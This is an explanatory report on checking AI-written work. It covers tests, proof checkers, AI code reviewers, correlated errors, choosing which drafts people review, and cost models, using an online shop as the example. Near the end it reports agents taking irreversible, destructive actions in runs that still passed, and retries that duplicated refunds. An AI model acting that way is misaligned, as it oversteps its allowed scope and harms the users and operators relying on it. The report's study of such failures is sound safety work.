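Other experiments that Oertel and colleagues review had mostly similar results. In one with 52 developers, those who learned a new programming library with AI help scored lower on a quiz about it, especially if they had let the AI write the code. In another, students who built a website with an agent could answer fewer questions about their own code than students who used a chatbot. A study of 21 developers found no major difference in understanding between those with and without AI, but participants who let the AI lead struggled to apply what they had done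 to new tasks.

The evidence about whole teams is weaker. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 43% said code review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the codebase and 38% disagreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A clear majority, 62%, said reviews felt less like a chance to mentor the author. In a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues, developers who inherited code written with AI help found it no harder to develop further than other code.

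How much this matters depends on whether agents can repair what they write. If they nearly always can, a team may need to understand its code no better than most programmers understand the machine instructions their programs turn into. But the shop's tests can confirm a repair only if someone knew what the refund code should do and wrote a test for it. And if an agent gets stuck during an outage, a developer who has never read the code has to learn it while customers wait.

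Companies could measure how well people understand the work they are responsible for, instead of guessing from review comments. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick finished pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance would take 90 audits. No AI company has yet tried these audits, so nobody knows how much of its work would pass.

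## Can tests and AI reviewers do part of the checking?

Automatic checks can find many defects before a person looks at a draft, but how much human reading they replace depends on the kind of check. A proof checker can make reading a proof unnecessary, whereas tests and AI reviewers miss some defects no matter how often a team runs them.

### What a pass establishes

The table lists four kinds of verifier, from the strongest guarantee to the weakest, and gives for each a defect in the online shop's code that it could miss.

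| Verifier | What a pass establishes | Defect that could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A stated property holds for every possible input | The stated property itself leaves out refunds |
| Type checker | Certain kinds of mistake can't happen, such as null where the code needs a list | The code adds a discount instead of subtracting it |
| Tests | The code gives the expected results on chosen examples | An empty basket crashes the checkout, because every test basket contains items |
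| AI reviewer | A model looked for problems and reported none | Anything the model overlooked or misjudged |

The weaker checks can assess more kinds of requirements. A proof checker can confirm only what someone has written in a formal language, and few software teams will have done that for a checkout page. An AI reviewer can comment on anything in a pull request, including whether the change does what the customer asked for.

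Tests can also reject correct work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit of the automatic checks in a set of coding tasks for agents. The audit found 28 faults in the checks, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

### A proof that nobody had to read

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one separately written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.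 By the day after the release, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, had certified the proof as correct.

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for confidence in the proof: the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accept every step. Programs can do nearly all the checking for the last three, but the first requires people who know both Lean and number theory.

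People had little to check in this case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had included a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, and experts had vetted the version in Mathlib, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof.

A badly worded statement can be hard to notice. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The faulty version refers to natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. Lean accepts it as a valid statement, though nobody could prove it. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

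OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knows only that a paper comes with checked code could easily assume so. For example, the Lean code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, proves only a corollary.

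Checking the statement can also take a lot of work. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean (2026) announced a fix for one that could have let a false proof through. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several checkers written by different people, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Breitner's own checker comes with a proof that it can't accept a false statement.

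### How far filtering can go

Most drafts can't have a proof, so a team relies on tests. Suppose 70% of the drafts for the shop are right, and the tests pass all of these and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts, 70 right ones and 6 wrong ones pass. The share of passing drafts that are wrong is

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.76 ≈ 7.9%

The tests have cut the error rate from 30% to 7.9%. If the developer asks for more drafts, it becomes more likely that at least one passes, but 7.9% of those that pass will still be wrong because each new draft has the same odds.

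Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this. If a is the chance that a draft is right and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all, then the chance of ending up with a right draft after N attempts is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is 0.70 and s is 0.76. The formula approaches a/s, or 92.1%, as N grows.

This calculation assumes that the model has a 70% chance of getting each task right. The result is worse if the model always gets seven of the shop's ten types of task right and always fails on the other three. More attempts at those three types can't produce a right draft, but they do give wrong drafts more chances to pass. The table shows both cases. In the remaining tasks, no draft passes.

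| Drafts per task | Right, if every task has a 70% chance | Wrong | Right, if three types in ten always fail | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 6.0% | 70% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 7.4% | 70% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 90.8% | 7.8% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 10 | 92.1% | 7.9% | 70% | 26.8% |

Real tasks fall somewhere in between. In older data that Iyengar analysed, a small model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them within ten attempts each. It solved only 61%, because it almost never solved about a third of the problems.

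Generating many drafts and keeping one that passes a check became popular in 2024. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported large gains from repeated attempts but warned that unit tests, which check small pieces of code on examples, are less thorough than proof checkers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan then showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that a test's mistakes set an upper limit on accuracy that more computing cannot raise.

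They had models write solutions to short programming tasks, accepted those that passed the usual tests, and then checked the accepted solutions with a much larger set of tests. Several weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers subtracted points for each wrong solution that passed the usual tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For weak models it could be zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all.

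Better tests raise the limit. If the shop's tests passed only 10% of wrong drafts, the error rate after filtering would fall from 7.9% to 4.1%. Rejecting some good drafts does little harm by comparison, as long as the team can ask for another draft. If the team gets only one attempt, those rejections can mean losing a lot of correct work. In another of Iyengar's analyses, an agent with one attempt at each problem fixed 32.5% of a set of software problems, but only 25.1% after an AI verifier filtered its attempts, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes.

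The share of wrong drafts that pass also depends on which model wrote them. Iyengar found that the same tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Better models seem to make subtler mistakes, although this comparison covers only older models. If the shop's error rate fell from 30% to 5% while the share of wrong drafts that pass doubled to 40%, the error rate after filtering would fall from 7.9% to 2.1%. That is about twice what it would be if the tests were still as effective as before.

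### How many bugs AI reviewers find

The best recent evidence about AI code reviewers comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, CRBugBench, uses 1,000 past pull requests, each with a known bug, from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers spotted about half of these bugs before the code was merged, and developers found and fixed the rest later. An agent reviews each pull request without being told it contains a bug, and a panel of three models decides whether any of the agent's comments identify the known one.

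In its top five comments, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs. The best result from a model released five months earlier was 47.7%. A review with Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Newer models may do better.

Yang and colleagues also tested 800 further tasks from two very large codebases at one company, where results were up to 25.5% lower than on open-source projects. Only 23% of the bugs in the company's code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowledge of the rest of the system or evidence from running it. The difference in how many bugs were visible explains about a fifth of the gap in results. Some of the rest may exist because the models had seen the open-source projects in training, whereas the company's code was private.

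The agents' main difficulty was recognising the bug. They opened the file containing it in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified it in only 56.2%. Code review often requires working out what a line will do, yet the agents ran code in only about 8% of their steps.

The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request, so the shop's 80 pull requests a week would bring about 500 comments, and someone would have to decide which were right. The 71.9% figure may be slightly too low, because three of the 40 bugs the researchers checked by hand weren't valid test cases.

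Litvak's experiment with ten psychology papers had similar results outside software. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, including a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the researchers measured many things and published only the flattering results.

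The 11 systems in Litvak's results caught 93 errors between them, but made more than 3,600 comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 of those comments. The other ten systems made over 3,100 and caught 22 errors that GPT-5.5 missed. That is about 140 comments for each extra error. Many of the comments were probably duplicates. Nobody checked which were correct, so some may also have pointed to genuine faults in the original papers.

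### When two checks miss the same defects

Two checks can be much better than one if they miss different defects. If one check misses a share m₁ of defects and another misses m₂, and their misses are independent, a defect gets past both with probability

m₁ × m₂

Suppose the shop's tests miss 20% of defects and an AI reviewer misses 30%. If the two miss defects independently, together they miss 6%. If 30 out of 100 drafts have a defect, an average of 1.8 defective drafts would get through both checks, compared with 6 if the shop used only the tests.

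The multiplication is valid only if defects that pass the tests are no harder than others for the AI reviewer to find. Suppose 15% of all defects come from unwritten requirements, and both checks always miss them. If each check's overall catch rate stays the same and the two miss other defects independently, together they miss about 16% of all defects, and 4.8 of every 100 drafts are defective but pass both checks. Adding more checks that also miss the defects from unwritten requirements could not reduce this below 4.5.

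Litvak's results show that the simple calculation can be far off. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, each error would have had about a 0.015% chance of getting past all of them, so the expected number of such errors would have been close to zero. There were seven. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

The misses of people and models overlap less than that. The human reviewers in CRBugBench caught half the bugs because of how Yang and colleagues assembled the benchmark. Adding the best agent would raise the total to 82.1%, compared with 86% if the agent's misses were independent of the reviewers'. The agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, so it was weaker where the reviewers needed help.

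Models may make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

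Voting suppresses a correct answer that only a few models give, whereas Litvak's pooled total counts an error if any one system finds it. With pooling, however, someone has to sort through every comment. When Yang and colleagues had an agent merge three reviews into one ranked list, results improved by only a few percentage points, and reviews from three different models worked no better than three from the same model. For most models, asking a single agent for a more comprehensive list helped more than merging and cost about the same as an ordinary review.

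Adding more AI judgements sometimes helps. Iyengar analysed answers to two sets of questions, each judged by eight models. On the mathematics questions, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models, so a majority vote of nine judgements was no better than a single judgement. On the hard science questions, nine judgements raised the share of right answers by 1 to 5 percentage points, because most of the models accepted fewer of the same wrong answers.

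Checks can also miss the same error because they rely on the same information. In one CRBugBench task, a code comment and the pull request's description both described intended behavior that the code didn't implement. Every model Yang and colleagues tested accepted the faulty line. Lijo's AI reviewer likewise checked too little when its instructions understated the error rate. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a system in which one model checks another's economic theory, and warns that a mistake made by both models would go unnoticed.

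The same can happen with tests. An agent that doesn't realise that refunds reduce a member's balance may write code that ignores refunds. If it then writes tests that contain only charges, they will all pass. A test that the developer writes from the shop's refund policy, without looking at the agent's code, is far more likely to expose the mistake. Lean's users follow the same principle when they check a proof with programs that different people wrote in different languages.

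### How AI comments change human review

Seeing an AI's comments can change which problems a person notices, even if the two would notice different problems working separately. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* by having 29 experienced developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems. The developers started a third of the reviews from comments written by GPT-4 and did another third without help.

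GPT-4's comments covered 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers found a median of 50% without help, and also 50% when they started from GPT-4's comments. If GPT-4 and the unaided developers had missed problems independently, their combined findings would have covered about 71%.

The reviewers who had GPT-4's help kept most of its comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, while those without help commented on 484. They reported a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time. AI prompts had a similar effect on the British breast-screening readers described earlier.

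In the remaining third of the reviews, the developers received comments, supposedly from an AI, that covered every planted problem. They usually kept them all, so good comments did improve the result. But the developers still saved no time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would catch more of the problems. The programs were also at most 528 lines long, and most of the planted problems made the code harder to maintain instead of making it fail. The tendency to look where the comments point could still matter with a better model, because any defects it missed would be in places it hadn't mentioned.

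Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has submitted their own. This would keep the two checks more independent. It also matches how Yang and colleagues arrived at 82.1%, since they combined bugs that people had already found with those an agent found later. A team that shows the AI's comments first may not reach that figure.

Developers often prefer the opposite order. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that they generally preferred getting an AI review at the start to asking for help when they wanted it, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. An early review can help a person understand an unfamiliar change, but the developers' preference doesn't show that it helps them catch more defects.

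The time savings are uncertain in everyday work too. In July 2023, Google gave an automatic commenting tool to a random half of its developers. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports no significant change in how long reviews took, how much time developers spent on them, or how many rounds of comments they needed. The tool checked whether code followed Google's recommended practices, so the result may not apply to agents that look for bugs. An AI review could save more time if the code's author used it to fix obvious defects before asking a colleague for a review.

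## How should an engineer build a workflow around an assumed error rate?

Tests, AI reviewers and people all miss defects, so a team has to decide how to combine them. In *Building AI products* (June 2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans sets out the reasoning for planning around errors. He had just applied for an Indian visa online, and when he asked ChatGPT how the process works, most of its points were partly or completely wrong. Evans says people can treat such answers as a science problem and wait for better models, or treat them as a product problem and design software that presumes the model will get things wrong.

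A general chatbot is a poor design for a workflow that assumes errors, because it gives a single fluent answer that looks certain and doesn't show which questions it handles badly. A search engine's list of links, by contrast, shows users that they still have to choose. Evans suggests limiting a product to a narrow domain, with buttons and forms that show what it can do. Another option is to hide the model inside ordinary software. The online shop could have a model suggest a category for each new product, on a form where staff confirm or change it with one click.

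In a follow-up essay, *Are better models better?*, Evans asked ChatGPT how many elevator operators worked in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982, but the model kept giving wrong numbers, even when it had the right document. For Evans, the bigger problem was that checking a number meant redoing all the research. Someone who asks for a draft email, by contrast, can usually see the mistakes.

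Evans also argued that models could not, in principle, be relied on for exact facts. That claim has held up less well. In Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs from company filings without a single wrong figure. But the design argument still holds, because a team can't easily find out that a model has become reliable without an easy way to check its answers.

### Questions to ask before using a draft

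In *How to tackle unreliability of coding assistants* (2023), Birgitta Böckeler, a developer at Thoughtworks, describes how an individual programmer can plan for errors. She poses questions that correspond closely to the quantities that determine whether a draft saves time.

| Böckeler's question | Example | Quantity it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Can I find out quickly whether this works? | A browser shows in seconds whether an unfamiliar HTML element exists, but testing server configuration takes longer | Checking time |
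| Can I rely on that feedback? | The assistant may have written the test as well as the code | Catch rate |
| What is my margin of error? | A throwaway prototype has a large one, and a security setting has a small one | Cost of an escaped defect |
| Do I need very recent information? | The answer depends on the version of a library | Error rate |

Böckeler also sets a time limit. She once spent about ten minutes trying to make an AI-written diagram work before she looked at the documentation and found that the syntax was completely wrong. A time limit caps how long a user spends on a bad draft when they can't tell how bad it is.

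She estimated that in 40–60% of situations, GitHub's assistant could get her 40–80% of the way to a solution. Her estimate was a guess about a 2023 tool, but it avoids the ambiguity of "70% right" by separating how often the tool helps from how much it helps.

*Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* (2025) sorts tasks by only two of these quantities, the cost of an error and the cost of checking. Both are low for a generated illustration. According to University of York guidance, such uses need little oversight. For credit decisions or summaries of medical results, the guidance advises teams to anticipate likely failures, prevent or detect them, and monitor the outcomes.

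### Measuring the error rate and pricing a mistake

A team can measure its error rate by auditing a random sample of drafts for each type of task. SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, uses this method to measure errors by caseworkers and applicants. Each month, every state draws a random sample of households. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and work out the correct payment. In the 2024 fiscal year, they counted an error only if it exceeded $56.

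The official SNAP error rate is the total amount overpaid or underpaid as a percentage of benefits, so large mistakes count for more than small ones. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of their benefit costs, according to *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026).

The shop needs a much smaller audit. If the developer examines 50 price imports and finds 15 defective, the true error rate probably lies between about 18% and 45%. That range is wide, but with Lijo's numbers the best checking time varies by less than five minutes across it. The developer would need hundreds of clean audits to justify dropping the check altogether.

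GitLab's *A Guide for Designing with AI* recommends collecting typical requests and acceptable answers early in a project. This forces a team to decide what users will ask for and what counts as a good result. Without that decision, two auditors could disagree about whether the same draft is defective.

An engineer may need to weight different kinds of mistake differently. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examines a program that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. The paper assumes, for illustration, that missing a warm day is as bad as paying for 100 expert reviews and that a false alarm is as bad as paying for three. If experts are always right, a prediction of safe water should go to an expert when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a warning should go to one when it has more than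 a 33% chance.

The shop could apply the same reasoning to prices. Selling a $400 coat for $40 does more harm than delaying a correct price by a day. A person should therefore check large price cuts even when the model is very likely to be right.

### How errors build up over several steps

Many workflows use one draft to produce the next. For a price import, a model might read the supplier's file, match each item to a product in the shop, and write the update. If each step is right with probability p, failures are independent and nobody repairs anything, N steps all succeed with probability

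p^N

Three steps at 70% therefore succeed together only 34% of the time. Twenty steps at 95% do hardly better, at 36%.

Checks and retries can change this considerably. Suppose an automatic check passes every right result and 20% of wrong ones, and the model tries again after a rejection. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the whole task succeeds this often:

| Arrangement | Three steps at 70% | Twenty steps at 95% |
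|---|---|---|
| No checks | 34% | 36% |
| One check at the end, one retry of the whole task | 52% | 54% |
| A check after every step, one retry per step | 65% | 79% |
| A check after every step, unlimited retries | 78% | 81% |

Checking each step also wastes less work. With one retry, the three-step task takes an average of about 3.5 step attempts if there is a check after each step, and about 4.6 if there is only one at the end, because a rejection at the end discards all three steps. With unlimited retries, a check that passed only 10% of wrong results would raise the three-step figure from 78% to 88%.

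A team without a good test can have the model vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into single steps and samples answers to each one until an answer is k votes ahead. If the right answer competes with only one wrong answer, a step succeeds with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, sampling answers to each step until one leads by two votes raises the success rate over twenty steps from 36% to about 95%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method can handle very long tasks. It needs answers that a program can compare, and like other kinds of voting, it fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

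Errors in real agent runs aren't independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of increasing length. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. The formula for independent errors predicts 33% for tasks about four times as long, but the model completed only 22%, possibly because agents tend to persist with an early mistake. On average, however, the ten models completed 76% of short tasks and 50.5% of the long ones, which is more than the formula's prediction of about 34%.

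Wang and colleagues note that the success rate can be well above or below p^N, partly because agents can recover from errors. In their invented example, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming a permanent failure. Without repairs, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without permanent failure. If each step also has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error, about 60% do.

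### Where to put the checks

Smaller steps help mainly because they are easier to check. Fithian estimates that splitting a half-hour coding task into three-minute pieces may barely improve each piece. But the shop's developer can see in seconds that an import read 2,000 rows and matched only 1,200 of them. Finding the same fault in a finished price update could take much longer.

A check is often most useful before the agent starts work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), runs failed most often because of errors in reasoning and planning. Before an agent writes the import, the developer can ask it which column holds the prices, what currency they are in, and what will happen to items that match no product. A wrong answer at that point takes a minute to correct.

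Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have addressed the original error in their 95 failed runs. An independent reviewer reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have done so in 74% of runs, setting the task's requirements and limits at the start in 67%, and checking the agent's beliefs against the actual files or websites in 43%. These are judgments about past runs, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

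An error can persist after it is detected. In 29 of the failed runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the faulty information. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the information that had caused the problem. Simple retries can also leave the cause in place. Restoring the agent to a saved state would have been enough in 35 of the runs, but in 56 the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

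Böckeler's later essay, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), suggests an order for the checks. Fast checks that need little compute, such as type checkers and short tests, run before the change is merged into the shared code. Slower ones, such as a broad AI review of the design, can run afterwards. Teams also write instructions that steer the agent before it acts, and they add an instruction or a check when a fault recurs.

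She doesn't think these controls are good enough yet to replace manual testing. Many teams that give agents a lot of freedom rely on AI-written tests, and no check can establish that code is correct if nobody clearly specified what it should do. Osmani's "trust but verify" pattern has the same weakness, since it depends on tests that cover the edge cases.

### Choosing which drafts people review

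People are usually the most expensive check, so a team needs a rule for choosing what they see. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested one on 750 audits of hospital records. An agent had to answer questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and to say how confident it was. The rule accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. If it accepts a share u of the answers, a share a of those are right, and clinicians get a share h of their cases right, the overall reliability is

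u × a + (1 − u) × h

Chatrath and colleagues used half the cases to choose a threshold for each of 16 AI systems and tested it on the other half. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. But humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's to reach the target of 76% reliability.

The difference came from how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4 about 60%. Across the 16 systems, this separation was almost unrelated to accuracy. A team that compares models only by error rate could therefore choose one that needs a third more reviewing.

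Comparing models at a single target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better indicator of whether its answers were correct. Yet clinicians had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest available threshold overshot the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence scores took only five values, and it met the target only when clinicians reviewed every case.

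Chatrath and colleagues didn't have clinicians review these cases. They assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, so no rule could make the whole system more than 90% reliable. To reach even 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. The experiments on human reviewers suggest that the 90% assumption is optimistic. Sonnet 5's rule would still have met the 76% target with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4's needed reviewers who were right about 81% of the time.

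Sending cases to a person raises accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the model on those cases. Yu and colleagues put the break-even point for their river predictions at about 93%. Review by an expert who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy, while review by one who was right 95% of the time raised it. The less experienced radiologists in the mammogram study did not meet this condition, since they did worse than they would have by copying the AI.

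A complicated rule for choosing which cases to review may not be worth building. Yu and colleagues combined six signs of uncertainty into a risk estimate, which ranked errors slightly better than the model's confidence did. But the simple confidence rule had a lower overall burden, equivalent to 0.42 expert reviews a day compared with 0.57. The six-signal estimate beat raw confidence for only six of the 12 prediction models they tried, as did a recalibrated confidence score.

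When the system was moved to ten other river stations, a separate check flagged every day's data as unfamiliar and sent it all to an expert. Sending everything to an expert was the cheapest policy at eight of the stations, but only if the experts made no mistakes and had unlimited time. The shop could likewise review every import from a new supplier until it has audited enough of them, if its reviewers have time.

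Showing reviewers where to look in a case may help more than choosing the right cases. Chohlas-Wood simulated a system in which AI compares SNAP applications with their supporting documents and flags discrepancies. In the simulation, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags.

Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions. The calculation assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes, 80% of flags are real errors, and reviewers correct 80% of those, so they correct about 7.7 errors an hour. It also assumes that checking one part of a case without a flag takes ten minutes, and that reviewers correct an error half the time when there is one. If 30% of those parts contained an error, reviewers would correct only 0.9 errors an hour. Nobody has yet shown that AI flags would be this accurate, and flags couldn't reveal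 income that an applicant never mentioned.

### Limiting the damage

A team can also limit the damage from defects that escape checking. The shop's agent could work on a copy of the database and need approval for refunds above $50. The shop could show new prices to 1% of customers first and keep the old prices so it can restore them. If such measures cut the time lost to a wrong price from ten hours to one, the best checking time in Lijo's example would fall from about 18 minutes to five and a half.

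But reversing a change only helps once someone notices it was wrong. An unnoticed defect can do harm for weeks before anyone restores the old version, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

Limiting what an agent may do is useful even when its final output passes every check. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that some runs that counted as successes included irreversible, destructive actions. A test of the shop's new price table wouldn't reveal that the agent had also deleted last year's orders.

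Retries can themselves cause damage. If an agent sends a $40 refund, the confirmation gets lost, and the agent tries again, the customer receives $80. In *UndoBench* (Wang et al., 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, this kind of retry duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. In another benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, adding keys to every such request cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. Unlike ordinary software, a model may word a request differently when it retries, so a key derived from the request's text may no longer match. The shop should therefore create the key outside the model, from the order number.

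Users also need a way to recover from failures. GitLab tells its designers to treat failures as a core part of using an AI feature, because they happen often. Its example of bad design is a tool that hits a hidden usage limit halfway through a long document, shows a vague error message and loses the user's work.

### Keeping the measurements current

Chatrath and colleagues recommend rerunning the whole evaluation after a material change to the model, its tools or the mix of tasks. If only the target or the cost of review changes, a team can recalculate the threshold from its old records. If the definition of a good result changes, the team can rescore the old drafts, as long as the records contain enough detail.

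A threshold also needs a margin. GLM-5.2 appeared to reach 76.2% reliability with human review of 10.9% of cases, but it failed to qualify for the 76% target because the statistical lower limit was 72.5%. Across all targets and systems, 46% of the rules qualified when the researchers aimed exactly at the target, and 95% qualified when they aimed five percentage points higher.

Böckeler asks whether checks that never find anything indicate good work or bad checks. An engineer can find out by regularly auditing accepted drafts. If a thorough audit also finds almost nothing, the drafts are probably good, but if it finds defects that the checks should have caught, the checks need repair.

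### A worked design for 1,000 drafts a month

Suppose the shop has grown and its agents now produce 1,000 drafts a month. Every input in this table is an assumption, which a real team would replace with its own measurements.

| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% |
| Automatic checks | Reject 70% of defective drafts and 5% of sound ones, at $3 a draft |
| Drafts that people review | The 200 riskiest that pass, containing 60% of the remaining defective drafts |
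| Human review | 15 minutes a draft, with a catch rate of 50% |
| Repairing a defective draft | 30 minutes |
| Dismissing a false alarm | 10 minutes |
| Monthly audit | 40 accepted drafts, at 30 minutes each |
| Escaped defect | 5 hours of staff time |
| Staff time | $100 an hour |

Some of these values are based on earlier evidence. An AI review by Claude Opus 5 cost about $3 in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. The 50% human catch rate is higher than most experiments found. The rule for choosing which drafts to review is slightly better than Sonnet 5's in the hospital audits, where the 30% of cases sent for review contained very roughly 58% of the model's errors.

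Of the 1,000 drafts, 300 are defective. The automatic checks reject 210 of these, along with 35 sound ones, and staff spend 111 hours dealing with the rejections. That leaves 755 drafts, 90 of them defective. People review 200 of the 755, including 54 defective ones, and catch 27. Reviewing and repairing takes another 64 hours. In total, 63 defective drafts go undetected, including 27 that reviewers miss and 36 that nobody reviews.

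Including 20 hours for the audit, the staff spend about 194 hours a month. Their work costs $19,400, the automatic checks cost $3,000 and the escaped defects cost $31,500, for a total of about $53,900. These totals exclude the time to specify the drafts, which is the same in every design, and do not account for the few defects that the audit would catch.

| Design, including the audit | Escaped defects | Staff hours before release | Total monthly cost |
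|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 300 | 20 | $152,000 |
| People review everything, no automatic checks | 150 | 345 | $109,500 |
| Automatic checks only | 90 | 131 | $61,100 |
| Automatic checks, people review the 200 riskiest | 63 | 194 | $53,900 |
| Automatic checks, people review all that pass | 45 | 342 | $59,700 |

Selective review takes the least total time here because an escaped defect is assumed to take five hours to deal with. Catching and repairing each defect takes about 2.4 hours of work among the 200 riskiest drafts but about 8.2 hours among the other 555, so only the riskiest drafts are worth reviewing. If an escaped defect took ten hours to deal with, the shop should review every draft that passes.

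The cheapest design may still let through too many defects. With these checks, 6.3% of the original drafts go out with a defect. Reviewing every draft that passes would lower that to 4.5%, which is still too high if the shop can accept only 2%. In that case, the shop would need better automatic checks or a model with a lower error rate.

The next table keeps the selective design and varies the error rate and the human catch rate. Each cell gives the number of escaped defects and the total monthly cost.

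| Error rate | Catch rate 25% | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77 ($60,000) | 63 ($53,900) | 50 ($47,900) |
| 15% | 38 ($35,400) | 32 ($32,400) | 25 ($29,300) |
| 5% | 13 ($19,000) | 11 ($18,000) | 8 ($17,000) |

The error rate matters much more than the reviewers' catch rate. Halving the error rate from 30% to 15% halves the escaped defects and saves $21,500 a month. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 75% halves the share of defects that reviewers miss, but it reduces escaped defects by only about a fifth and saves $6,100. At a 30% error rate, 36 defects would escape even if reviewers were perfect, because reviewers never see the drafts that contain them. If people reviewed every draft that passed, halving the share they miss would reduce escaped defects as much as halving the error rate.

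The automatic checks have as much effect on escaped defects as the model does. If they rejected 85% of defective drafts instead of 70%, escaped defects would fall from 63 to about 32. The rule for choosing drafts matters less, but choosing the 200 at random would let about 78 defects escape, slightly more than if reviewers had a catch rate of 25%.

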